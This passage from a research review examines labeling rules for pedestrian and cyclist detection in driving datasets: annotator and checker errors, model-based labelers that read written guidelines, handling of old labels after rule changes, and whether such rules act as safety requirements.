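If annotators forget a rule on mannequins 30% of the time and checkers fix half of the mistakes, 15% of mannequins keep the wrong label. If the checkers also wrongly change 5% of the correct labels, 18.5% of mannequins end up mislabeled. Checkers who misread the rule can make the labels less accurate than they were before checking.

### Labels that break the rules

Vats and colleagues show masks from two moments in one Waymo scene. The earlier masks follow Waymo's rule that small carried items belong to the pedestrian, and the later ones break it. The team writes that Waymo's labels often break the rules but gives no rate. Waymo may have had separate instructions for masks, since the reprinted rules mention bounding boxes and the masks use a different list of classes, but that would not explain why two frames of the same scene differ.

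Recounts of KITTI found many more pedestrians than the original labels included. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) relabeled part of the dataset from scratch, and the number of pedestrians rose from 896 to 1,469. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) also started with 896 pedestrians, in 1,497 images, and found 1,567. Its annotators could answer "maybe" when asked whether a box contained a pedestrian, and the team kept boxes with a probability above 0.5. It counted 384 errors in the original labels: 228 missing people and 156 badly placed boxes. With other probability and height limits, the number of errors ranged from 4% to 76% of the original number of labels.

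These figures don't measure how well KITTI's annotators followed their instructions. The annotators deliberately left objects in "don't care" regions unlabeled, so a missing pedestrian label may be an oversight or may follow the rules. The distinction matters to companies that buy labels, because retraining annotators won't fix a bad instruction. Practitioners who reviewed an error taxonomy by Saeeda and colleagues found it useful for tracing errors to their causes, reviewing suppliers and improving guidelines.

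### Longer text, pictures and professional staff

The best experiment on how instructions affect annotators used images from keyhole surgery. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), 864 people outlined the instruments in these images. 156 of them worked for four annotation companies, and 708 were crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each person saw only one of three sets of instructions.

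| Instructions | Slides | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 | 168 |
| Extended text, with counterexamples and uncommon cases | 10 | 446 |
| Extended text with pictures, including rare cases | 16 | 961 |

Every company, and the crowdworkers as a group, labeled the same 234 images four times with each set of instructions, for a total of 14,040 labeled images. The team compared the outlines with high-quality reference labels using the Dice score, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. They counted a score of zero as a severe error because it typically meant the annotator had missed an instrument completely.

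Extending the text of the instructions made no significant difference. Adding pictures to the extended text cut severe errors by 14% to 52%, depending on the provider. With pictures, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times those with minimal text. The gains came mainly on difficult images, such as dark ones or those with crossing instruments. The pictures did not significantly improve annotators' outlines of the instruments they had found.

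Using professional staff made a larger difference than adding pictures. Their odds of a severe error were 0.09 times those of crowdworkers under the same conditions. With minimal text instructions, the median Dice score was 0.93 for professional staff and 0.67 for crowdworkers, or IoUs of about 0.87 and 0.50. The two groups used different labeling software, which may explain some of the gap.

A follow-up study, *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), measured what quality checkers add by comparing labels from before and after the companies' own checks. The 34 checkers did this work as part of what looked like an ordinary project. With the longer instructions, checking left the median Dice score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Most severe errors remained after checking. Annotators whose instructions included pictures did far better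 without a checker than annotators with minimal text did with one. The checkers had the same instructions as the annotators, so they could hardly enforce a rule that was missing from them. Checking was more likely to help on images with underexposed, overlapping or partly hidden objects, all of which are common in street scenes.

Rädsch and colleagues expect their findings to apply in other fields, but they tested only one dataset, and Rädsch had worked for understand.ai, the company that sponsored the labels. For driving, the direction of the effects is probably more reliable than their size. Missing a pedestrian is the same sort of error as missing an instrument, and a picture of someone pushing a bicycle should clarify a case that a paragraph leaves unclear. But the surgical task had only one kind of object to find, and its longest instructions had fewer than a thousand words. Annotators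 of street scenes may have a 140-page guideline, and they often need to remember a policy about an object they can already see. The instructions with pictures also had twice as many words as the extended text, so the pictures may not account for all of the improvement, although the earlier increase in words had not improved the labels.

### Models that receive the rules

Software that labels images can now take written rules as input. Vats and colleagues gave several models the single word "pedestrian", a condensed version of Waymo's pedestrian rules, or the full rules. Because they distrusted Waymo's masks, they collected 130 images whose existing masks followed the rules and drew 101 of them at random. The images come from 55 scenes, and some show rain or night scenes. The table gives the average per-image IoU between predicted and labeled pixels.

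| Model | One word | Condensed rules | Full rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 43.4% | 36.5% | 23.4% |
| LISA-13B | 66.7% | 41.0% | 20.2% |
| GroundedSAM | 75.0% | 20.8% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 71.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash in a checking loop | – | – | 80.6% |

LISA and GroundedSAM take short phrases as prompts, and long instructions make their results much worse. With the full rules, LISA-7B's recall rose from 46% to 80% but its precision fell from 85% to 24%, so it was marking much more of each image. It may have treated the posters and mannequins in the exclusion list as objects to mark.

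Gemini, a general-purpose model from Google, can read the rules, but they helped it only a little. The full version raised its score by 1.2 points and the condensed version by 3.6. GroundedSAM, prompted with one word, scored higher than Gemini did with any version of the rules. This suggests that most of the score depends on finding ordinary pedestrians and outlining them well.

The checking loop divides the work among several steps:

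1. A small model describes the image, and a search program uses the description to retrieve the eight most relevant rules. The reprinted list has eleven, so this may not remove much.
2. The "Worker", which is Gemini, draws boxes around pedestrians. SAM, a model that outlines objects, turns the boxes into masks.
3. The "Supervisor", which is Gemini with a different prompt, compares the masks with the rules. It lists missing objects, false ones and poor outlines, and cites a rule for each missing or false object.
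4. A second Supervisor prompt proposes boxes for the missing and false objects, and another model discards proposals that don't match their descriptions.
5. The Worker corrects the masks, and a small program decides whether another round is worthwhile.

The loop runs for two to four rounds and costs about 0.9 cents per image. Retrieving the relevant rules raised the score from 69.0% to 73.9%, and the Supervisor raised it to 80.6%. Checking helped much more here than at the annotation companies, perhaps because the first attempts had more errors. The system still made mistakes. In one image, it left out a handheld umbrella after applying the rule against objects larger than 2 meters, and in another it removed one cyclist from the pedestrian class but missed a second.

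A test of 101 images is large enough to show that the loop beats a single attempt by Gemini, since the gap is 11.6 points and three runs of the loop varied by only about 0.6. It can't show how often the system follows any particular rule, because the average combines rule violations with ordinary errors in outlines and the paper has no separate results for each rule. Violations also affect the score by different amounts. If a handbag makes up 3% of a pedestrian's mask, a labeler that leaves it out still scores an IoU of 97% for that person. If it marks a poster as large as the only real pedestrian in the image, the IoU falls to about 50%.

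The choice of images also prevents a comparison with human annotators. The team selected only images whose masks already followed the rules, which removed the scenes where annotators had broken them. Those scenes may well be the harder ones, and the human labels on the remaining scenes are perfect by definition.

### Storing past corrections

The checking loop starts over with each image, so it can make and correct the same mistake hundreds of times. In September 2026 the same team presented *InsightSeg*, which stores successful corrections. If the Supervisor's list of problems shrinks by at least one missing or false object, and no round makes the results much worse, another prompt produces a one-sentence lesson, for example that reflections in shop windows are not pedestrians. The software links the lesson to the part of the image that caused the error. If a later image contains a similar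 patch, the Worker receives the lesson before its first attempt.

| Test | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, first attempt | 73.8% | 78.9% |
| Waymo, final result | 80.6% | 83.5% |
| Waymo, average rounds of correction | 2.66 | 1.01 |
| Cityscapes, first attempt | 48.1% | 49.0% |
| Cityscapes, final result | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Cityscapes, average rounds of correction | 2.33 | 1.28 |

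The Waymo test uses the earlier selection of images, which numbers 102 according to the new paper. The Cityscapes test covers all 500 validation images, which nobody filtered for compliance, so some apparent errors may be faults in the labels. Many of the people are also tiny. On Cityscapes, memory raised the precision of the first attempt from 66% to 72% but lowered its recall from 61% to 58%. The lessons seem to have made the Worker less likely to mark people at all, which is a bad tradeoff if the labels are for training a driving system.

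Whether a lesson is stored depends only on the Supervisor's judgment, not on the human labels. If the Supervisor misreads a rule, the error could become a lesson for every similar image. Deliberately inserting irrelevant lessons barely changed the score (73.3% against 73.8%), but a lesson that is relevant and wrong could do more harm. People can at least read the stored lessons and delete bad ones, which they can't do with a human annotator's habits.

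In *InsightSeg*'s tests of newer models on the Waymo images, SAM 3 scored 34.0%, with 90% precision but only 36% recall, and Seg-Zero, a model trained to reason before it segments, scored 72.0%. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash raised the first-attempt score from 73.8% to 75.8% but lowered the final score without memory from 80.6% to 79.1%. With memory, the final score reached 84.1%. On this task, the checking loop affected the score more than the choice between these two versions of Gemini.

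### Whether instructions help other models

Tests outside driving also found small benefits. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 sets of images on specialized subjects, with instructions for each class. Adding the instructions and example images to the class names improved Qwen2.5-VL's results but considerably worsened Gemini 2.5 Pro's. *DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, 2026) used 20 of these sets and found that Gemini 3 Pro's mean average precision rose from 21.9% with class names to 23.0% with written instructions and 23.9% with example images as well. The images, which help human annotators, lowered the scores of all four Qwen models tested. The smaller version of Qwen3-VL fell from 11.4% to 7.0%.

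Gare and colleagues got better results by letting a model rewrite its own instructions. The model narrows the definition to exclude its false detections, then broadens it to include the objects it missed. Together with a separate check of each detection, this raised the larger Qwen3-VL model's score from 11.9% to 21.6%. The rewritten definition is fitted to the example labels, so if annotators had regularly left handbags out of their boxes, it would probably exclude handbags, whatever the original instructions required.

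The closest test in driving uses the published guidelines of nuScenes and PandaSet, another driving dataset. In *AutoExpert*, Ma, Hua and Kong (2025) built a system to draw 3D cuboids from the guidelines' descriptions and a few example images, which they took from the datasets' own training data to avoid copyright problems. Their best system reached a mean average precision of 25.4% on nuScenes, compared with 12.1% for the best existing method.

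Much of the written guideline never reaches the detector in this system. A language model reads each class description and suggests five terms for it, and the team keeps whichever terms work best, such as "law enforcement officer" for the class "police-officer". The rest has to come from the example images, including the rule that a bicycle's box contains its rider. In one failure, the system marked bicycles in a crowd individually, although the guidelines call for labeling them together. The guidelines also define a separate class for children, but the system hardly distinguished them from adults. With a single lidar scan, average precision was 59.3% for adults and 3.4% for children.

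### Recovering rules from a finished dataset

When a dataset's instructions are unavailable, researchers can try to infer them from its labels. Chang, Ferroni and colleagues (2023), in *Thinking Like an Annotator*, did this for nuImages, whose real instructions are public, and for COCO, whose instructions they could not obtain. Their program looks for pairs of a short text and an example image that together represent a class.

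The program first cuts every image into patches, which the language-and-image model CLIP can compare with texts and other images. For each class, it tries the available pairs of text and image, such as the words "garbage bin" with a labeled picture of one, and keeps the pair that best retrieves other images containing the class. It then keeps adding the pair that most improves retrieval, up to four pairs in total. The team measured average precision among the first 1,000 images retrieved from data the program had not used.

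| nuImages class | Class names and synonyms from the real instructions | Recovered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.3% | 12.0% |
| Child | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Bicycle | 24.6% | 29.1% |
| Stroller | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Wheelchair | 2.0% | 14.7% |
| Average of 23 classes | 8.8% | 15.4% |

Pairs made from the example pictures in the real instructions averaged only 3.1%. This doesn't mean the recovered instructions are better for people, because the program chose its examples to suit CLIP, while the examples in the real instructions were chosen for annotators. The wheelchair result is also uncertain, since only 33 images contain a wheelchair.

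Chang and colleagues asked nine people which of two sets of pictures would better guide their labeling. The participants preferred the recovered set 44% of the time. Both sets appeared beneath the original written description, so the test did not show whether anyone could label without the written rule.

The method has no negative examples, which is a serious gap for rules about pedestrians. If a gallery of labeled pedestrians contains no mannequins, the instructions may exclude them, the annotators may have overlooked them, or the cars may never have passed any. Examples also cannot show exactly where a limit lies. If annotators include an umbrella in the box but leave out a ladder, they could be following Waymo's 2-meter limit, a 1.5-meter limit, or a rule that ladders never count. Waymo's instruction to leave doubtful figures unlabeled would be almost impossible to infer, because it depends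 on what the annotator could make out.

A better method would also search the unlabeled parts of the images. Suppose a detector finds *k* unlabeled mannequins. If annotators meant to label such objects and independently overlooked each one with probability *m*, they would overlook all of them with probability *m*ᵏ. If *m* is 10%, that probability is 1% for two mannequins and one in 100,000 for five. A handful of cases could therefore rule out independent oversights. They couldn't distinguish a written exclusion from a shared habit, so the method would recover the rule as the annotators applied it.

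Language models cannot yet replace the original document. When Robicheaux and colleagues had GPT-4o write instructions from class names and example images, it often overlooked the images and relied on the names. People had to check all the instructions and add missing details.

### Testing a written rule

When a model labels images from written rules, an engineer can change one sentence, run the model again on the same images and see which labels change. This is much harder with human annotators, who remember the old rule and whose labeling varies from day to day. The checking loop by Vats and colleagues also records the rule behind many corrections, so a reviewer could list every figure the system removed under the mannequin rule and check whether any were living people.

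To test that rule properly, an engineer would need to choose images for the purpose and score each one as a pass or fail. If the labeler correctly left out 300 mannequins in a row, its true error rate on similar ones would be below about 1%, at 95% confidence. The test would also need as many images of people standing still in similar poses, because a labeler that ignored every motionless figure would pass on the mannequins. None of the studies here includes such a test, though it is technically possible.

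Some rules would have to change before anyone could test them. Waymo's rule on "small items" is testable because it sets a limit of 2 meters, even if the model applied that limit badly to an umbrella. The rule on doubtful figures has no fixed answer, because a figure that puzzles a tired annotator may be obvious to a model that can enlarge the image. Vats and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous or conflicting instructions make their system less stable. That instability could be useful, because if repeated runs label the same figure differently, the wording may need attention before annotators spend months applying it.

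A written rule can therefore serve as a testable specification for the labeler. Engineers would have to run the same tests on the detector trained on the resulting labels, because it is a separate model. Passing them would show that the detector reports people and leaves out mannequins, as the rule requires. Engineers would still have to decide whether a vehicle should ignore mannequins.

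## How are labeling rules changed, and what happens to the old labels?

An engineer can rewrite a wrong or incomplete labeling rule in minutes, but the labels that annotators drew under the old rule stay in the training data until someone finds and changes them.

### From an odd case to a new rule

Suppose a company tells annotators to draw one box around a bicycle and its rider but does not mention trailers. Its recording vehicles then start to pass cyclists towing children in trailers. Most annotators leave the trailer unlabeled, so it counts as background, and a vehicle using a detector trained on these labels may cross too close behind the bicycle.

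Companies often find such cases by looking for scenes where their software does badly. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's AI team, described this process, which he called a data engine, on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. Engineers train a network, put it in cars, watch for rare scenes that it handles poorly, collect and label more scenes of that kind, and train it again. To collect them, Tesla used triggers, hand-written checks that run in customers' cars and pick out scenes of a chosen type. The newsletter Dynamically Typed put the number of triggers at 221 in 2021.

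Another method is to collect data on which the detector's predictions are uncertain. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023), an interview study of the Swedish car industry, quotes someone working on autonomous driving who selects data this way. Fong and colleagues used a detector's uncertainty to help choose about three quarters of the nuImages pictures, and paid particular attention to rare classes such as bicycles.

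However, uncertainty is a poor guide to gaps in the instructions. If trailers are unlabeled throughout the training data, the detector will learn to give them consistently low scores, and a search for uncertain outputs will miss them. An annotator or test driver who notices a child in a trailer is more likely to point out the gap.

The annotator then needs someone to ask. According to *Software 2.0 by Andrej Karpathy*, Collins's notes on a 2018 talk, Karpathy wanted tools that let a confused labeler escalate a case for someone to resolve later, and said no such toolchain existed yet. Full Stack Deep Learning's course notes, *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), add a second route, in which the software flags any object that two labelers marked differently. That would catch the trailer even if neither labeler had doubts.

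*InfraParis* told its annotators to mark doubtful objects as "unlabeled" and to write down any new kind of object. Its appendix shows the resulting decisions in captioned pictures. Stone balls at the roadside are labeled as poles, a pedestrian waiting area in the middle of the road is labeled as sidewalk, and an advertising device stays unlabeled. Each caption works as a small rule, although the paper presents the captions as examples of how it resolved ambiguous images.

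In Stanford eCorner's *Raw Data + Human Insight = High-Quality AI* (2022), Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, described a different approach, in which the company tracks which edge cases each annotator gets wrong and sends that person examples to study. This makes sense when the rule is clear and the annotator has not understood it. If thirty annotators disagree about trailers, the fault is more likely in the instructions, and studying more examples would teach all thirty an answer that the customer may never have chosen. In the short clip, Wang used parsley and melanomas as examples and did not explain how Scale refers a case to its customer.

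### Who makes the ruling and what record remains

In the trailer example, an engineer at the company might decide that a trailer carrying a child gets its own box in the cyclist class because it moves with the bicycle. Several other people could make that decision instead.

At Kognic, annotators can't use a new revision of the instructions until Kognic's experts have added some configuration. The vendor's staff therefore handle every new rule before it takes effect, but the documentation describes their job as technical setup, not as a review of the rule.

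In *Tesla AI day 2021*, a transcript of a company presentation, Karpathy says Tesla moved its labeling in-house because an outside labeling company had been very slow and its quality was "not amazing". Tesla replaced the company with more than 1,000 labelers who worked near the engineers. This presumably shortened the time between a labeler's question and an engineer's answer, but the event was partly meant to recruit staff, and nobody on stage described how Tesla settled a disputed rule.

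*Writing labeling guidelines for autonomy and multi-sensor use cases* (2024), written by an employee of the vendor Segments.ai, reports that customers typically send a list of categories and attributes but often leave out the rules for applying them. It describes these rules as mostly answers to questions that come up during labeling, and suggests that the customer's engineers label some samples themselves and write down every doubt. Labeling a bicycle trailer, for example, would probably show them that a rule is missing.

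Some rulings are never written into the instructions. A quality expert at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues that supervisors may change a label because they read the rule differently from the annotator. A perception expert at the same company described adding a property partway through a project and sending finished batches back for correction. Saeeda and colleagues found that teams often have to adapt to such changes without updated documents or training. The ruling is then recorded only in the labels, where it looks like any other inconsistency.

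Heyn and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from group interviews with 19 people at three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company. They count inconsistent manual labels and missing guidelines for the annotation process among the most critical problems. Employees of Kognic and of Zenseact, which develops driving software, co-wrote the study, so both vendor and customer contributed. Data maintenance seems to have received less attention. At a workshop where practitioners voted on the main difficulties in specifying data, "data maintainability" got none of the 46 votes, though "future-proof dataset" got about four.

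The Segments.ai guide recommends recording the date the document changed, the date annotators started using the new version, the version number, and the person responsible for each change. Both dates matter because labels drawn between them follow the old rule even though the new one is already in the document. The guide also recommends keeping a log of questions and edge cases with reference images.

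That list of four includes neither the reason for the change nor the treatment of old labels. Kognic's locked revisions let an engineer find every label made before the trailer rule, but the company's documentation does not mention a field for the reason either. Someone who wants to simplify the instructions three years later needs to know whether the trailer rule was added because a vehicle nearly hit a child or because the boxes looked untidy.

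### Choices for the old labels, and their cost

InfraParis is one of the few datasets with published labor figures. Annotators spent about 1.5 hours outlining everything in each image, and the research team spent another 20 minutes checking it. Redoing all 7,301 images at that rate would take about 13,400 hours, or nearly eight years of full-time work for one person. If a changed rule affected only 3% of the images, redoing those 219 would take about 400 hours.

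Someone still has to find the 219 images. Looking at every image for an assumed 30 seconds adds about 60 hours. The table also uses assumed times of 10 minutes to correct and check one object and 2 minutes to mark it as an ignore region.

| Response to the new rule | Hours | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel every image | 13,400 | Annotators make new mistakes in images that were fine |
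| Find the affected images and redo them | 460 | Overlooked images keep the old rule |
| Find them and correct only the affected object | 100 | The same |
| Find them and mark the object as ignored | 70 | The detector learns nothing from these objects |
| Convert the labels with a script | programming time | A script can't restore what nobody recorded |
| Keep both versions | 0 | Training examples contradict each other |

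In the two quickest kinds of correction, most of the time goes into finding the affected images. Engineers can shorten this step by using a detector to search for trailers. If the search returns 600 images that include 90% of the affected ones, a person can check them in 5 hours, but about 22 images will still have labels that follow the old rule. That may be acceptable in training data, but every image in a test set is worth checking, because a correct detection of an overlooked trailer is counted as a false alarm. For a company with ten million images, checking each one for 30 seconds would take 83,000 hours, so an automatic search is the only realistic option.

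Good records from the first round of labeling make the search easier. The notes that InfraParis annotators kept on new kinds of object would be a good place to start. The "unlabeled" class would be too large to help much, since it covers 41% of the dataset's pixels.

Correcting labels can cost more than these figures indicate. A data scientist at a supplier told Saeeda and colleagues that fixing errors caused by tight budgets had cost three times as much as labeling the data properly would have. Relabeling an image from scratch costs about the same as labeling it the first time, so the factor of three presumably includes other work, such as finding the errors and retraining. This is one person's estimate, without supporting figures.

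Keeping both versions requires no relabeling and may be harmless if new data soon outnumber the old. Suppose the archive contains 900 unlabeled trailers and the first new recordings add 100 labeled ones. If the detector can't distinguish old images from new, the best score it can give a trailer is 0.1, because only one trailer in ten has a label. The company would have to collect 800 more labeled trailers to raise that score to 0.5. Marking the 900 old trailers as ignored would have a larger effect immediately, because every trailer left in training would have the right label. The marks don't have to be precise, so a detector trained on the new labels could place them.

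A script can convert old labels to a new rule if they contain at least as much detail as the rule requires. It can merge classes or delete boxes with fewer than five lidar points, but it can't split a class or add a box around a trailer that nobody marked.

Scripts can also do most of a conversion and leave the rest to annotators. Panoptic nuScenes, an extension of nuScenes, gives a class to each of 1.1 billion lidar points. Fong and colleagues report that the team used the existing boxes to label the points on objects. Annotators then corrected points that lay in more than one box or close to the ground, such as those around a vehicle's wheels. Where boxes overlapped, the team labeled the shared points as noise, which affected less than 0.8% of the points in any class. The conversion also carried over the boxes' omissions, so a person without a box stayed part of the background unless someone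 labeled them point by point.

### How the nuScenes team checked its labels

Fong and colleagues, of the nuScenes team, write that companies usually outsource annotation to vendors that do not reveal how they check their work, and that nuScenes did the same with Scale. If Scale's checkers decided how to label unclear cases during their undocumented rounds of review, nuScenes users have no record of those decisions.

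The team's own manual review of every track and cuboid took the most time. Reviewers did it in the 3D viewer that the annotators had used, then watched a video of each scene for missing objects, because it is easy to lose the overview in an interactive editor. Three partly automated steps followed:

1. They enforced the rules on orientation. The front of a vehicle should be one of its shorter sides, and the front of a barrier or cone should be the longer side that faces the main road. People looked at the exceptions.
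2. They displayed every object with an unusual size or location and corrected the errors by hand. Construction vehicles varied most in size.
3. They checked that each object had a full set of attributes that suited its class.

These three steps apply written conventions to finished labels, as a relabeling campaign does. They work because software can test each convention. A similar script could flag a bicycle without a rider attribute or an adult labeled as 60 centimeters tall. The team depended on people watching the videos to find missing objects, such as a wheelchair user nobody had labeled, because a script like this could not flag them.

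Running the scripted checks last is a good choice because they also catch mistakes that reviewers made while correcting something else. But Fong and colleagues do not report how many labels changed at any step, so nobody outside the team can judge how good the vendor's labels were on delivery, or which conventions annotators found hardest to follow. A count of corrections for each rule would be easy to keep and would help engineers see which sentences in the guidelines to rewrite.

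### Comparing scores across versions

A changed rule also makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 cyclists, 30 of whom are towing a child in a trailer. Last year's labels left the trailers out, and this year's add a box for each one. The old detector finds 900 cyclists and no trailers. The new one, trained on corrected labels, finds 905 cyclists and 20 trailers. The table gives the share of labeled objects that each detector finds.

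| Detector | Old test labels | New test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 90.0% | 87.4% |
| New | 90.5% | 89.8% |

A manager who compares last year's published 90.0% with this year's 89.8% will conclude that the detector has become slightly worse, although it now finds more cyclists and trailers. Relabeling can also make an unchanged detector look better, as it did when Chan and colleagues cleaned up the KITTI test labels.

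Paired scoring avoids both mistakes. The team scores both detectors on both versions of the labels and compares only figures in the same column. Here the new detector is ahead by 0.5 points on the old labels and 2.4 points on the new ones. Precision figures also need to be compared within a column, because the new detector's 20 trailer detections count as false alarms under the old labels. Paired scoring takes very little work if engineers have saved the old detector's output, because they can rescore it without running the detector again.

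For this to work, the team has to keep the old test labels, scoring code and matching version of the instructions, and attach a version number to every published result. It should also report the affected cases separately, because "20 of 30 trailers, up from none" is more informative than a gain of 2.4 points and stays meaningful after the next revision.

A test set in which only some labels follow the new rule is worse than one that follows either rule throughout, because no detector that treats all trailers the same way can get a perfect score. If annotators have added boxes for 15 of 30 trailers, a detector that finds every cyclist and every trailer gets 15 false alarms, and one that ignores trailers misses 15 labeled objects.

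A new labeling rule for one kind of object may also affect how well the detector finds others. Karpathy explained at the 2021 event that Tesla's network had shared layers that fed a separate output stage for each task, such as detecting objects or reading traffic lights. As long as the shared layers stayed fixed, engineers could therefore change the data for one task without revalidating all the others, which can take a lot of work. But Tesla retrained the whole network from time to time, and a relabeled class could then change the results for every task.

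### Automatic labeling

Software that draws the labels can make a revision much faster. At the same Tesla event, Ashok Elluswamy described a case in which a truck dumped snow in front of a car and the network lost track of the vehicle ahead. Tesla collected similar clips from customers' cars, and its software labeled 10,000 of them within a week, which Elluswamy estimated would have taken people several months. In simulated scenes, the software already has the position of every object, so engineers only have to write code for a new type of label.

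In such systems, people apply some of the labeling rules and programs apply the rest. Karpathy said on the podcast that people at Tesla marked which pixels belonged to a car or a person, while software calculated positions in 3D. If the rules for a class change, people still have to look at the images again, but a change in how far a box extends may only require rerunning the program.

Some labeling rules are in code instead of in the instructions. Tesla's labeling software kept labeling pedestrians when cars blocked them from view, because it could use later frames in which they reappeared. Other companies might write this down as a rule for annotators. Someone who read only Tesla's instructions for human labelers might never learn that the company had chosen to label hidden pedestrians.

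Later frames also help with rules that depend on what happens next, for example when a motionless figure outside a shop turns around and walks away. Fong and colleagues write that more and more research groups are building offline labelers of this kind because drawing 3D boxes by hand is slow and expensive. They cite BEVFormer v2, a camera-based detector whose nuScenes detection score rose from 0.498 to 0.529 when it could also use future frames.

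Since 2025, researchers have also tested automatic labelers that take the written rules as input, which could cut the cost of revision more than Tesla's system did. At 0.9 cents per image, the checking loop by Vats and colleagues could process all 7,301 InfraParis images for about $66. However, it marks only pedestrians, while the InfraParis annotators outlined 20 classes, and it still makes mistakes. If people spent 20 minutes checking each result, as the InfraParis team did, the checking would take about 2,400 hours.

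Engineers could cut that time by running the labeler on the archive twice, once with the old wording and once with the new, and sending people only the images whose labels differ. Some labels would differ by chance, and engineers could estimate how many by running the old wording again. Published tests of these labelers use research datasets, and it isn't clear how many companies revise their production labels this way.

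Automatic labels also need a more detailed record than human ones. A newer model can produce different labels from the same rules, so reproducing a label requires a record of the model, its settings and any stored corrections, as well as the version of the instructions. A stored correction may also continue to affect labels after the rule changes. For example, if the labeler has stored the correction that trailers are not part of a cyclist, it may keep leaving them out of every similar image until someone deletes the correction, even though the instructions now require trailers to be boxed.

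## Has anyone reviewed these rules as safety requirements?

A new rule for labeling bicycle trailers changes what a vehicle detects, but it can be added to the labeling instructions after an annotator asks a question, without any safety engineer hearing about it. This matters only if labeling rules act as requirements on the vehicle, and there are serious arguments that they don't.

### Are labeling rules requirements?

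*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SMIRK is an emergency-braking demonstrator that runs in a simulator. One requirement is that the software identify pedestrians within 80 meters with 93% accuracy, but the requirement doesn't define a pedestrian. When people label the data, the definition comes from their instructions, and engineers check the 93% against test labels made under those same instructions.

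Suppose a test drive passes 1,000 people, 20 of whom use wheelchairs, and the instructions leave wheelchair users unlabeled. A detector that finds 912 of the other 980 people and none of the wheelchair users scores 93.1%. If annotators had labeled everyone, the same detector would score 91.2%. If the required score falls between the two, the labeling rule determines whether the detector passes.

Engineers have to translate a safety requirement on the whole vehicle, such as not hitting people, into requirements on its parts. This answers the objection that safety requirements apply only to the vehicle and that labels are just an internal means of meeting them. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI, the British standards body. Hawkins starts with an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000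 miles and derives a requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 meters, then a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, and finally rules for the data. One of these rules is that a box must contain the whole sign even if something hides part of it. That is an amodal labeling rule, and the 0.90 would mean something different if annotators boxed only the visible part.

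Some systems brake only for certain classes of object, so the stronger objection, that planners can avoid any solid object whatever its class, doesn't always hold. SMIRK's radar finds objects on a collision course, but the car brakes only if the camera software recognizes a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues count braking for an animal or a traffic cone as a false alarm.

Even a vehicle that avoids all obstacles needs classes to anticipate movement. At an average walking speed, someone standing a meter from the car's path can enter it in about 0.8 seconds. A car traveling at 50 km/h covers 11 meters in that time and needs 14 meters to stop, even if it brakes immediately at 7 meters per second squared. A planner can slow the car beforehand if the person is classified as a pedestrian, but a planner that treats unclassified objects as stationary, as Uber's software did in Tempe, would not anticipate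 the movement.

Developers also test vehicles on the road, where missing a person is a failure regardless of the labels. This works well for common situations but poorly for rare ones. A system would have to encounter 300 wheelchair users without missing any to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than about 1% of them. At an assumed rate of one wheelchair user crossing the road every 5,000 miles, that would take 1.5 million miles of driving. Retraining the detector would weaken the evidence, because the new version might behave differently.

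The last objection is that vehicles may soon need fewer labels. In end-to-end driving, a single network learns to turn sensor data into a planned path. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, sorts these systems into three families: those that still detect objects as an intermediate step, those that plan without any explicit perception task, and those that build on models combining vision and language.

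The objection is strongest for the second family. Such a network can learn to slow down for wheelchair users by imitating drivers who do, even if nobody ever labeled a wheelchair user. Evaluating the network without labels is harder. A test that counts planned paths through labeled boxes will miss a path through an unlabeled person. New kinds of annotation also require new instructions. For example, Abbaspour and colleagues mention labels that link what a scene shows to the driving decision it should cause, and someone has to define what counts as a cause.

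A labeling rule therefore works as a requirement to the extent that the detector's classes control what the vehicle does and engineers approve the detector using labels made under the same rule. Both conditions apply to a camera-based braking system that responds only to recognized road users. The case for treating the rule as a requirement is weaker for a robotaxi with several lidars and a check for obstacles of any kind, and weakest for a network without perception labels that engineers test on real outcomes.

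### What standards ask about labels

A standard can regulate how labels are stored, whether they are accurate, or whether the definition behind them is right. The last two correspond roughly to verification and validation. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that verification confirms that something meets its specified requirements, while validation confirms that it suits its intended use. If annotators skipped every mannequin as instructed, the dataset would pass verification, but validation should include asking whether that instruction was right.

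OpenLABEL is mainly about format. ASAM, an automotive standards association, describes in its concept paper for the standard a common file structure for objects, actions and the relations between them. The standard leaves the meaning of most values to the user, so one annotator may call an object "Person" and another "Pedestrian". Users can link a label to an ontology, a published set of definitions, but they choose which one. The format can support better labeling rules than most datasets use. For example, annotators could give a woman one identity throughout a scene, record walking and riding as actions that start and stop, and link her to her bicycle, but they would have to be instructed to do so.

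The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning in any field, including medicine and banking. Its guidance on organizing the labeling of training data can help a company get consistent labels, but it is too general to determine whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a cyclist.

ISO 21448, often called SOTIF, comes closer to the definition. It covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. A detector that ignores wheelchair users because its training labels left them out fits this description well. In the process that Borg and colleagues summarize, developers identify risks, look for the conditions that trigger them, and modify the system if the remaining risk is too high. They then test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. An analyst could trace a missed pedestrian back to a labeling rule this way, but only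 if they thought to check the labeling rules.

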